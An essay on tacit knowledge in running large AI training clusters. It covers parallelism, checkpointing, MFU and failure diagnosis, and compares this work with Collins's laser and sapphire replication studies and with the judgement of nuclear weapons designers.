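# Tacit knowledge in large-scale AI training infrastructure

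## What tacit knowledge is, and what training-infrastructure engineers do

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people pass on through personal contact and that nobody has put, or perhaps could put, into words, diagrams or formulas. Philosophers and sociologists developed the idea using the examples of cyclists, doctors, physicists and weapons designers. It also fits the newer trade of building and running the clusters on which companies train large AI models. A cluster is a group of machines holding thousands of linked chips, and a training run, one continuous effort to train a model, can keep all of them busy for weeks. The engineers who keep a run going work from manuals, code and published papers. They also draw on experience, and it is not obvious how much of their work depends on it.

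Suppose someone copied every document and line of code at a frontier laboratory (a company that builds the most capable models) and gave the copy to able newcomers with the same chips. Could those newcomers, or an AI system given the same files, run the laboratory's next large training job?

The answer affects how soon AI systems could take over this part of AI development. They can read whatever is already in files, but they can't use skill that exists only in engineers' heads until somebody writes it down or they learn it some other way. The answer also affects how fast a newcomer with money and chips can catch up. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The model has 501.3 billion parameters and went through four weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on about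 10,500 chips. A company can therefore do this work for its first release. But it can also hire engineers who learned the work elsewhere, so fast followers are poor evidence that the documents are enough.

### Unwritten and unwritable

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science, starts his book *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Thornton (2020), in *tacit knowledge*, treats this line as a manifesto. The standard example is riding a bicycle. Polanyi (1962) points out in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist may not know how he keeps his balance, or may be quite wrong about it, and still ride.

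MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to building nuclear weapons. The version of their study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* defines explicit knowledge as information or instructions that can be put into words or symbols, and therefore stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means such as a computer file. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put completely into that form. They also use the example of riding a bicycle, which has no textbooks and which adults teach children by showing them how and encouraging them through repeated mistakes.

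Some tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, and some is knowledge that its holder can't state as a rule. Suppose an engineer has learned that a certain network switch misbehaves after a software update, and has never told anyone. Her knowledge is tacit only because nobody has asked, and a paragraph in a runbook (written instructions for handling a known kind of failure) would make it explicit. But when she looks at a wobbling error curve and judges that it will settle by itself, she may be right nine times in ten and still be unable to give a rule for the judgment. If most of what the files lack is of the first kind, engineers only need time to write it down, but if most is of the second kind, a newcomer could read everything and still be unable to make such judgments.

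Polanyi thought the second sort was common. Textbooks teach a medical student the symptoms of diseases, he wrote, but the knowledge is useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside. Of his examples, this is probably the closest to an engineer working on a failing cluster. He also allowed that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, and that trainers can use the results, though the learner must still find the knack of putting the pieces together. Codification means turning tacit knowledge into text, data or software that others can use, and by Polanyi's account it is only partly possible.

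Polanyi's argument that some knowledge can never be told is weaker than his examples. He held that a surgeon's knowledge of how the organs are arranged in the body cannot be put into words, even by someone who has maps of a thousand thin slices of it. Thornton objects that Polanyi also says the slices fully determine the arrangement. In that case the slices, together with a note of how they fit, look like an explicit statement of what the surgeon knows. Thornton prefers a narrower view, that tacit knowledge is practical knowledge that people can express only by demonstrating it on an actual case. This seems the safer claim, and it still implies that people who have the files but no one to show them the work will have trouble.

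The sociologist Harry Collins, whose work on physicists produced a list of five kinds of tacit knowledge, makes a different distinction in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. He separates what people could describe if they took the trouble from bodily skill and from knowledge that belongs to a whole society. Little of a training engineer's work depends on bodily skill, so the open question in his scheme is how much of their tacit knowledge engineers could describe if they tried. Even good documents can fall short. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that the journals carried very good information on a new type of laser, but that nobody who worked from the articles alone got one to work.

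MacKenzie and Spinardi also called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. When they were writing, that often meant asking an expert for rules and typing them in. But people learn to ride a bicycle by practice, not from rules, so a person or a machine may be able to learn by practice what nobody can write down.

### One model on thousands of chips

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeats a short cycle called a step. The chips run a batch of text through the model to get predictions (the forward pass), and a formula turns the errors into a single number, the loss. The chips then work backwards to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss (the backward pass). An optimizer uses these results, called gradients, to adjust every parameter slightly. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training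 LLMs on a Supercomputer*, describes a run at the US government's Argonne National Laboratory that took about 154,000 steps to process 7.77 trillion tokens (fragments of words), or some 50 million tokens a step.

No single chip can hold a large model in training. Foreman's accounting gives 16 bytes per parameter once the gradients and the optimizer's own records are in memory. At that rate a model of 340 billion parameters needs about 5.4 terabytes, and a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, has 192 gigabytes. Engineers therefore use distributed training, which splits one model's training across many chips that must exchange results at every step. There are several ways to make the split:

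- In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips has its own copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. At the end of the step the groups average their gradients, so that all copies stay the same.
- Tensor parallelism cuts up the calculations inside each layer of the model. The chips have to combine partial results in every layer, which makes for constant traffic.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different chips different layers. Small portions of the batch move down the line, as on an assembly line, and the difficulty is to keep every station busy.

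Large runs combine them. Lecture slides by Deepak Narayanan list a tensor split of 8, a pipeline split of 12 and 64 data-parallel copies for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which makes 8 × 12 × 64 = 6,144 chips.

Chips exchange most of their data through collective operations, in which every chip in a group contributes numbers and receives the combined result. No chip can move on until the last has joined. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Meta's network for about 100,000 GPUs (the chips most laboratories train on), the delay between chips in different buildings is 30 times the delay within a rack. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside one machine where they can, and let the data-parallel copies sit far apart. They also try to keep chips calculating while data is in transit. According to *How to Parallelize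 a Transformer for Training*, a Google DeepMind guide, the speed of a whole cluster depends on how well they do this.

Because every chip depends on every other, one failure can stop the job. The run can then restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state that includes the parameters, the optimizer's records, the step number and the position in the data. For a model of 20 billion parameters, Foreman measured a checkpoint of 232 gigabytes, and a plain save held up training for about 24 seconds. Saving more often takes more time but loses less work when something breaks, so his rule is to choose the interval at which the two losses are equal. If a save takes d seconds, failures come every M seconds on average, and a crash falls on average halfway between saves, that interval is √(2dM). With a 24-second save and a failure every three hours, it is 720 seconds, or twelve minutes.

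The usual measure of how well a cluster is working is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical computing speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of infrastructure, divides the model's observed FLOPs per second by the peak FLOPs per second of all the chips together. Nobody counts operations one by one. Each parameter costs about six FLOPs per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which gives

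MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (chips × peak FLOPs per second of one chip)

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adds a term for the computation that relates each token to the others in its text. This term grows with the length of the text, and a rough calculation can leave it out.

In the Nemotron example, each token requires 6 × 340 billion, or about 2.04 trillion, FLOPs. An H100 chip peaks at 989.4 trillion FLOPs per second, so 6,144 of them peak at about 6.08 × 10¹⁸. At Narayanan's figure of roughly 405 trillion useful FLOPs per second per chip, the cluster processes about 1.22 million tokens a second, which takes 2.49 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per second. Dividing 2.49 by 6.08 gives an MFU of 41%.

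Other teams report lower figures. Reflection AI gives 21% for Beam in steady running and 18% when warm-up after restarts is included, and Foreman's 20-billion-parameter runs reach about 17 to 22%. These figures depend partly on the model and the chips, so they can't be used to rank the engineers. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for any one token, so its chips must store and move a lot of data for each operation the formula counts. To judge a figure like 21%, engineers have to know what that model should reach on those chips.

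### What the engineers do

The first job is to bring up the cluster, where ordinary steps can go wrong because of its size. Starting a Python program makes each process look up thousands of small files, which takes seconds on a laptop. Foreman found that when 50,000 processes do this at once on a shared file system, the first training step is delayed by minutes. His remedy is to copy the software once to a few machines and have them pass it on to the others. Before a real run, his team also trains for 50 steps and checks that loss, gradient size and peak memory match an earlier baseline exactly. Tests on a few machines can still miss problems. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a 504-GPU cluster in which several Korean firms took part, mentions a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 machines but never with two to four.

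Engineers next choose how to split the model, which *How to Scale Your Model*, the larger guide from Google DeepMind, calls "a simple question with a surprisingly complicated answer". Foreman advises starting with data parallelism and adding tensor and then pipeline splits only when memory limits require it. The choice rarely stays fixed. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that settings from small-scale tests are often poor at large scale, so engineers keep tuning while the job runs. Over three months and 778,135 jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, 9,582 of some 55,000 recorded incidents were restarts that engineers chose to make, mostly to change code or data.

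Once the run starts, someone has to monitor it, mainly by watching the loss, the size of the gradients and the MFU. ByteDance's monitoring software treats a fivefold jump in loss or gradient size as a fault. That rule catches large anomalies, but smaller ones leave more to an engineer's judgment.

Many failures are easy to diagnose. Wan and colleagues call a failure explicit when an error message or exit code points to the problem. Software at ByteDance typically detected these failures within about a minute and found the source in two to fifteen minutes. Implicit failures, about 11% of the incidents, come with no such message or code, and engineers use most of their diagnostic skill on them.

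The most common failure is a hang, in which one chip fails to join a collective operation and all the others wait for it. Nothing crashes, but the log stops. By default, the standard communication software times out only after 30 or 60 minutes. To find the cause, Salpekar and colleagues build a graph of which operations and chips are waiting for which others, then look at the ends of its branches.

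A straggler is a slow chip or machine that holds up all the others. It still works, so it may produce no error code, and because the whole job slows down together, every machine looks equally slow. Meta's engineers look for the chip that spends the least time in collective operations, which is usually the straggler because it arrives last and never has to wait. Lablup's operators had no speed readings for individual steps, and spotted slow machines only by noticing that some sessions ran slower than others. Lablup cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which 59% of large jobs on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs had stragglers of this kind.

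Loss spikes are sudden rises in the model's training error. Some pass, but others end with the loss becoming "NaN" (not a number). Engineers may skip the batches of data that seem to have set off the spike, or change settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the parameters. But bad data, a bug and a faulty chip can all produce the same loss curve. Wan and colleagues traced four NaN cases in one month of large jobs, three to the infrastructure and one to the engineers' own code.

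Faulty chips are hardest to catch when they cause silent data corruption, which means they produce wrong results without reporting an error. One bad gradient is averaged with the others and the result goes to every copy of the model, so the source of the error is hard to trace. This rarely happens on any one chip, but it is routine in clusters of thousands. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults, reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. On a later Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical problems of this kind to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days.

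Engineers then have to decide whether to carry on or to stop and restart, and if they restart, from which checkpoint, on which machines and with which version of the code. Stopping can take up much of the training time. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, and a conventional restart takes about 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes in 18, or 44%, for training. Carrying on can waste even more time if the model is getting worse without anyone noticing. Foreman first asks whether the fault is transient and will clear on a retry, or systemic and will recur. ByteDance's software follows a fixed order, first removing machines that fail a test, then retrying, then undoing recent code changes, and only after that replaying the job on small groups of machines to find the faulty one. Even so, when a job crashes just after a code change, it is unclear whether the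 new code or the hardware caused the crash.

Engineers also decide which machines to leave out next time. At Lablup, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions over 73 days. Some of the excluded machines had confirmed faults, some had only run slowly, and operators kept others out as a precaution.

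## How physicists copied a laser and a crystal measurement

No sociologist has tested what strangers could do with a frontier AI laboratory's files. But physicists often try to reproduce one another's work, and Collins closely followed attempts to copy a gas laser in the early 1970s and a measurement on sapphire crystals in the late 1990s. In both cases, capable people with suitable equipment failed while they worked from documents, and most of those who later succeeded had spent time with someone who could already do it. It is less clear why the documents weren't enough.

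### The TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories wanted more power from gas lasers, so they tried running them at higher gas pressure. The current that makes the gas emit laser light has to pass through it evenly, but at higher pressures the current tends to collapse into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning. A Canadian defence laboratory prevented this by firing pulses too short for an arc to form, and sent them across the tube instead of along it to keep the voltage manageable. It had a working device early in 1968, kept it secret for two years, and in 1970 announced the Transversely Excited Atmospheric Pressure CO₂ laser, or TEA laser.

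The TEA laser was small and cheap. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) put the cost at £500 to £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would already own. Someone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, by asking people at each one to name others. As a check, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through research grant applications, and searched for articles that cited the original papers. The questionnaire turned up three laboratories, the grant applications four and the citation search one, all of them already on his list. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain. Success was easy to recognise because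 the device either lased or didn't, and he told Physics Today that a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Scientists learned to build one through visits, telephone calls and moves of staff. Four of the twelve links in Collins's diagram of the main transfers of information involved somebody moving for a long period, for example on a fellowship or a student placement. Most links also depended on people who already knew each other. One came about because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of somebody who worked elsewhere in the source laboratory.

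Scientists who visited a laboratory with a working laser often still failed to build one, and went back or telephoned again. Collins thought these failures inevitable, because the people with working lasers didn't understand what made the lasers work. One builder told him he had four theories of the device that contradicted one another. A British group built what they took to be an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere, couldn't get it to lase, and gave up.

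Two of Collins's cases concern inductance, the tendency of a wire or coil to resist a sudden change in current, which matters a great deal when pulses are short. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory noticed that another laboratory's laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, a part that people then thought insignificant. He noticed this only because of his previous experience. In the interview with Physics Today, Collins described a similar problem with the lead that joins a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode. A circuit diagram shows the lead as a line but doesn't give its length. Someone working from the diagram naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench, which makes the lead too long for the laser to work. Someone who has visited a working laser builds a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

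One laboratory tried to make its electrodes more accurately than necessary. The source laboratory had supplied equations for their curved shape and given the impression that the machining had to be very accurate, which the other laboratory found impossible. The equations were correct but didn't show how little the exact shape mattered. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that an exchange of information would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

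He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself.

### The sapphire measurement

The second study is about how long a crystal rings. Physicists describe this with a quality factor, or Q, which is higher when a vibration dies away more slowly. Q is π times the frequency times the time the vibration takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. The crystals in this study vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so a vibration would take about 53 minutes to shrink that much with a Q of 4×10⁸, and less than seven minutes with a Q of 5×10⁷.

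Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, which would add less noise to the signal. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had claimed values of up to 4×10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that nobody outside Moscow got above about 5×10⁷ until the summer of 1999. Some Western physicists doubted the results. The Russians might also have had special crystals grown for military use, and they did nothing to clear this up.

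The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it and pumps out the air. The experimenter then sets the crystal ringing with an electric field and uses a laser to watch the vibration fade. Energy can leak away at the clamp, through friction between the thread and the crystal, into the leftover air, or into the thread itself if its natural frequency is close to the crystal's. Mistakes therefore nearly always make the reading too low. The experimenter can't tell from the number alone which fault is responsible or whether the crystal is a poor one, much as an engineer can't tell from a low MFU alone what is causing it.

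In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. Nobody measured a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it, but never measured a Q above about 2×10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had told them, but they still believed him. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and in mid-June, after another week's work, the group measured a Q of over 10⁸, the first such measurement in the West. A Glasgow physicist who had worked beside Checkhov later repeated the measurement at Stanford, on American-grown sapphire and with no Russian present.

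The results on American-grown crystals rule out special Russian sapphire as the explanation. They don't prove that the visits made the difference, since by then the Glasgow group had also had another year of practice. But what the group learned from Checkhov is known in some detail, and most of it changed how they worked.

The Glasgow group learned patience from Checkhov. They used to be tempted to accept a figure after getting it several times in a morning, but he would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed it. The group had also been pumping out the chamber for about two and a half hours before every measurement. Checkhov halved this time by accepting ten to a hundred times more leftover air in trial runs, and kept the best vacuum for the final measurement.

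The Glasgow group had hung their crystals on threads about as long as those in a real detector, but Checkhov used the shortest thread he could. The natural frequencies of a short thread are further apart, so one of them is less likely to match the crystal's. Braginsky's book shows a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing for a schematic.

The book also mentions that a film of fat, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal. It doesn't give the amount, which turned out to be critical. With too much grease the crystal wobbles, and with too little the thread sticks and slips. Checkhov had two ways of getting it right. He would grease a thick silk thread with lard, wipe it, and hang the crystal in it so that the thread left a thin ring of grease on the crystal, then rehang the crystal on a finer thread that sat in the ring. Or he would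 grease the fine thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Only some of the Glasgow physicists had the right skin for this, so the laboratory notebook recorded whose grease was on which thread. On a run that Collins watched, one of them judged from the look of the ring that there was slightly too little grease, but couldn't quantify the right amount.

### Five reasons why a written account falls short

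Collins used the sapphire study to draw up a list of five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pass on through personal contact. Several cases from the earlier laser study fit the list.

- Concealed knowledge consists of details that the expert could state but withholds or has no room to print. Some laser builders withheld details from rivals. The vacuum that Checkhov used in trial runs is more likely a matter of room, since a published report would not normally mention it.
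- Mismatched salience means that the expert doesn't realise a detail needs saying, and the learner doesn't know to ask. The length of the thread is an example, although Collins allows that both it and the trial vacuum could count as concealed knowledge instead.
- Ostensive knowledge is what people can show or point at but can't adequately describe. The Russians had described the clamp in print, but words for "how carefully" are inexact. The Glasgow group understood how much care it needed only when they saw Checkhov adjust it again and again.
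- Unrecognized knowledge is something the expert does that matters, without knowing that it matters. The learner picks up the habit, and neither of them notices. Collins puts parts of the choice of thread, the clamping and the greasing here.
- Uncognized knowledge is ability, like speaking grammatically, that its owner can't explain and may never be able to. Collins found none of it passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups had already learned how to do physics. He included it partly because it matters in arguments about whether computers could ever fully match people.

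One skill can belong to several of these kinds. Collins places the greasing under mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognized knowledge. The Russians could state in print that grease mattered but could only show how much to use, and they may not have known every reason their way of applying it worked. Even if they had written down everything they could, a reader would still have had to find the amount by trial and error.

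The unrecognized kind of tacit knowledge may not be knowledge at all. Collins later wrote that laser builders who copied an existing design built in a short top lead without knowing why it mattered. Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013), objects that nobody in this story seems to have known anything about the lead, and that its length was just copied along with the rest of the design. He is probably right that "knowledge" is the wrong word, but the copiers still got a laser that worked. Someone who copied a frontier laboratory's code would benefit in the same way, because a configuration file contains every setting exactly, including those whose importance nobody has noticed. Code leaves out much less than a circuit diagram, which doesn't show the length of the lead, but it still doesn't include habits such as which reading an engineer looks at first.

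### How a craft becomes routine

Collins also describes four ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. First, people meet and watch each other work, and details that one side had hidden, overlooked or been unable to describe become obvious to the other. Second, as the science advances, practitioners discover what they had been doing without noticing, and can then pass it on without meeting. Third, a skill can spread from person to person until most of the field has it, even though nobody can yet describe it. Fourth, someone may devise a turnkey method, a procedure packaged so that users no longer need the skill it once took. Two Canadian firms were already manufacturing TEA lasers when Collins wrote in 1974, and one British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own.

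These routes differ greatly in how much they help a newcomer who has only the files. Once practitioners understand a detail, they can put it in a manual, and anyone with the money can buy a packaged device. But when a skill has spread only from person to person, the files may be no more complete than before. Experienced people might then call the work easy, and a newcomer couldn't tell how much they had learned from one another.

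Collins suggested that scientists could reduce this problem by reporting how difficult the work had been, which he called a "second-order measure of skill". Someone who believed that anyone can learn to ride a bicycle in one minute would fall off for a few minutes, decide that bicycles can't be ridden, and never learn. In an example Collins invented, the experimenters report that their first success took 17 months and about 165 day-long runs. They now need about seven two-hour runs for a new sample, with a range of roughly one to 13. He admitted that under current conventions such a statement would look like weakness.

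A company could do the same for a training run by publishing how many starts failed before its first stable run and how many failed before its latest. Readers would then know how long to keep trying, though not how to fix what went wrong.

The Glasgow group persevered because they trusted Checkhov. A week of watching him work had convinced them, before they had seen him measure a high Q. Collins concluded that trust leads to successful repetition as well as resulting from it. One physicist told him that a helium–neon laser takes so much patience to start that nobody would believe it could lase unless they already knew it could. Newcomers to large training runs have this kind of assurance because many companies have released models that they trained on thousands of chips.

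### When nobody knows the right answer

A laser builder knows what a working laser should do, and the Glasgow group had the Moscow figure to aim for. Collins told Physics Today that in 1972, while driving across Nevada after visiting physicists who were building gravitational-wave detectors, he realised their case was different. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland had claimed to detect such waves, and other physicists disputed his claim. Collins had meant to trace how people learned to build a working detector, but he couldn't say which detectors worked because the physicists themselves disagreed about it.

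He named this problem the experimenters' regress. To know whether an experiment was done properly, one has to know the correct outcome. But if the correct outcome is in dispute, the only way to find it is to do the experiment properly. Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the dispute, since each side can argue that the other did it badly. In Collins's account, the scientists find further reasons for one view or the other and eventually settle it by broad agreement.

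Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, finds a tension in Collins's work. Collins is a realist about tacit knowledge, holding that some people have the skill and others lack it, but when he writes about the regress he treats the result as something that scientists construct. The two positions are compatible if the regress applies only to disputed results, and Collins does restrict it this way. The problem also exists outside physics. *Replication after Collins* (2025), an ethnography of psychologists who repeat earlier experiments, describes how the work makes them reflect on what should count as the same experiment and the same result.

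Training engineers, like laser builders, can usually tell whether something works. A job that hangs has plainly failed, and MFU has a known ceiling. But when a team trains a larger model than anyone has trained before, they can't determine exactly what the loss should be from earlier runs. They may then disagree about whether a disappointing loss curve means something is broken or the model is simply no better than that.

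### Withheld, or impossible to write down?

There is good evidence that scientists held details back from the early laser papers. Collins had no doubt that these papers were little more than claims to have been first. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered every question from visitors but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. Several laboratories feared that larger ones would take their ideas and get ahead. If the papers failed only because details were held back, a newcomer with a complete copy of a laboratory's internal files would have little to worry about.

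Experts may also have reasons to exaggerate how much of their skill can't be put into words. An engineer, for example, may want to be hard to replace. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that people have used the unclear line between tacit and explicit knowledge in labour conflicts and to protect their professional autonomy.

In 2021 Collins praised the journals, which would make concealment a poor explanation, but his 1974 paper is much harsher about the early articles. He wrote that paper while the laboratories were still building their lasers, so it is probably the better guide to what information readers had at the time.

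He answered the objection by pointing to failures where nobody seemed to be hiding anything, though he agreed that scientists do hide things and put concealment first on his list of five. In his book *Changing Order* (1985), in a passage that the course page *Collins* reproduces, he writes that even when information flowed freely from someone with a working laser, a learner was unlikely to succeed without extended contact, and that some never succeeded. The cases of the transformer and the electrodes suggest why. Scientists at the source laboratories couldn't have told their visitors what mattered, because they didn't know themselves.

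He also describes, in a footnote, a later article whose authors withheld very little. It included scale drawings, electrical layouts, photographs, instructions for making a special machining tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory that set out to build the laser from the article first telephoned the authors to check that the printed tolerances were correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to have another firm machine them.

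This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a detailed document must be enough, but it doesn't show that the missing knowledge couldn't be put into words. The readers learned it over the telephone, so the authors could have printed it. Collins also didn't yet know whether this laser would work. The problem with the long lead is similar, since it took years of laser building to find but takes only a sentence to explain.

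The laser study therefore gives strong evidence that the documents of the time were not enough to copy the laser, and fairly good evidence that honesty alone would not have made them enough. It gives little evidence of skill that nobody could ever write down. The grease and the clamp in the sapphire study are better candidates for such skill. But even there, an experimenter might weigh a thread before and after greasing and publish the difference, though nobody in the study seems to have tried.

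Both studies also have limits as guides to other fields. Collins warned that the laser was probably an unusually good case for his argument, because the field was new and much of the skill was in visible objects. Some groups also managed without a teacher. A British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser, and in July 1999 an Australian group mentioned that it had independently repeated the sapphire result using tungsten wire. People can rediscover a skill by trial and error if they have enough time and equipment. Rediscovery costs far more for a company that trains models than it did with a £2,000 laser, because each attempt can occupy thousands of chips.

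### Whether a group shares its skill

The philosopher Stephen Turner disputes the assumption, made in most writing on tacit knowledge, that the members of a group share it. He made the argument in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994) and summarises it in *Tacitness in Practice Theory* (2013). Theorists see people working together successfully and infer that they must have the same unspoken framework in their heads. Turner objects that this would require a "little short of magical" means of transmission, which put the same framework into each head without error, although ordinary explanation in words is full of errors.

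Turner's alternative is habit. A teacher corrects a learner until the performance is good enough, which makes their performances alike but not necessarily anything inside the two people. In *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner, 2025), he says that people don't have "cookie cutter brains". What they share is public, such as the objects they use and the activities they perform together. His example is American Indians, who became skilled riders after Europeans brought horses, and who perhaps took little or nothing from European ways of riding.

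Turner's argument doesn't contradict the main findings about the laser and the sapphire. He accepts that people have skills they can't put into words, and that they acquire them through practice and correction. The physicists in Glasgow learned to get a high Q, but on his account each may have done so with habits different from Checkhov's.

Collins discussed Turner's book in his 2001 chapter "What is Tacit Knowledge?". He went on to argue that individuals only borrow tacit knowledge, which belongs to a whole society. *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* quotes his example of language, where no single speaker decides what is correct and speakers as a group keep changing it. Balancing on a bicycle is a bodily skill, he adds, but riding one in traffic also takes knowledge of unspoken conventions. An abstract on Cardiff University's *Publications* page likewise describes expertise as the property of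 groups, which people acquire by spending time among experts. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) replies that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact, which he thinks is enough to explain how they come to understand one another without anything collective.

Turner and Collins agree on more than this exchange suggests. In *Introduction*, Turner reports Collins's view that one thing can replace another without working the same way inside, which is close to Turner's own point about training. They differ over what a team would lose if its members left. If Turner is right, a training team has no single body of know-how to record. Two engineers might handle a loss spike equally well for different reasons, and anyone writing a runbook would have to ask both. If Collins is right, part of what they know is how their colleagues currently do things, and a record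 of it would go out of date as the team's practices changed.

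## How weapons designers' judgement was passed on, lost and rebuilt

Nuclear weapons laboratories have had to find out what a team loses when its members leave. Their designers retire, and the full-scale tests those designers learned from have stopped, but the laboratories must still keep the weapons working. These laboratories are also more like an AI company than the physics groups in Glasgow and Moscow were. A few people could build a TEA laser for £2,000, but a first nuclear weapon took thousands of people from many trades, and a full-scale test costs too much to repeat often.

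MacKenzie and Spinardi tried to find out how much of this work depends on tacit knowledge. They studied the history of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, and compared how other countries built the bomb. They had no security clearance, so they asked how designers work rather than asking about particular weapons.

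### A laboratory planned for 43 people

Physicists who joined Los Alamos in April 1943 heard five introductory lectures by the theorist Robert Serber, which contained the basic idea of the bomb. Some of them expected the rest to be easy. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to go, because it would be obvious how to put a bomb together once factories had produced the nuclear material. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought in 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plans were for 38 physicists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff.

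Part of this growth came from a decision to purify one of the materials on site, but the practical work was also much harder than expected. The scientists had assumed they could buy one of the main parts from the armed forces, but ended up designing and testing most of it themselves. They hired an entomologist and other biologists, who knew how to handle very small samples. They didn't entirely trust their new punched-card machines, so a group of women, mostly scientists' wives, spent weeks doing arithmetic on hand-operated calculators. In one branch of physics that the theorists knew less well, their work was too formal until Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist, talked the problems through with them and gave them a feel for the physics.

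This history shows how badly experts can underestimate practical work, but it is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge. Nobody had built a bomb before, so there was no complete set of instructions to test. The physicists may also have lacked only knowledge that metallurgists and engineers could have put into words. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this possibility but think the record suggests otherwise. They hold that view tentatively because the historians who compiled the record were not investigating this question.

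The newcomers at Los Alamos also brought a lot of skill with them. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, that amateur radio was the common hobby of technically minded American men between the wars. It taught them to solder, read circuit diagrams and find out why a set had stopped working. Able newcomers with a copy of an AI laboratory's files would also have general skills of this kind, and how far they got would depend partly on where they had worked before.

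### Knowing when to trust the code

By the late 1980s weapons design had become more routine, and some designers found it dull. They worked with simulation programs, called codes, of 100,000 to a million lines. The codes were based on mostly well-established physics, but they approximated it and left parts out. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the codes explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half.

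The laboratories therefore adjusted each code until it reproduced the results of past nuclear tests, and designers did not use a new code before then. Even so, test results almost never matched the predictions exactly. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the energy released came within 25% of it. Sometimes nobody could explain why a weapon had released much less energy than predicted, or why a code had given the right answer.

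A nuclear test couldn't settle such questions because it gave mostly totals, such as the energy released, and didn't show designers what had happened at each moment. Instruments in the most useful places would have stopped the device from working. Several models could fit the same total, and one of them might then fail badly in a new design. Designers couldn't tell in advance which designs were at risk. To learn more, the United States used between 10% and 30% of its tests to investigate the models.

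Designers filled this gap with what they called judgement, a feel for what will work, which parts of a code to trust, and how much a weapon's age, the temperature or a small change in manufacture will matter. A newcomer with a good background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy.

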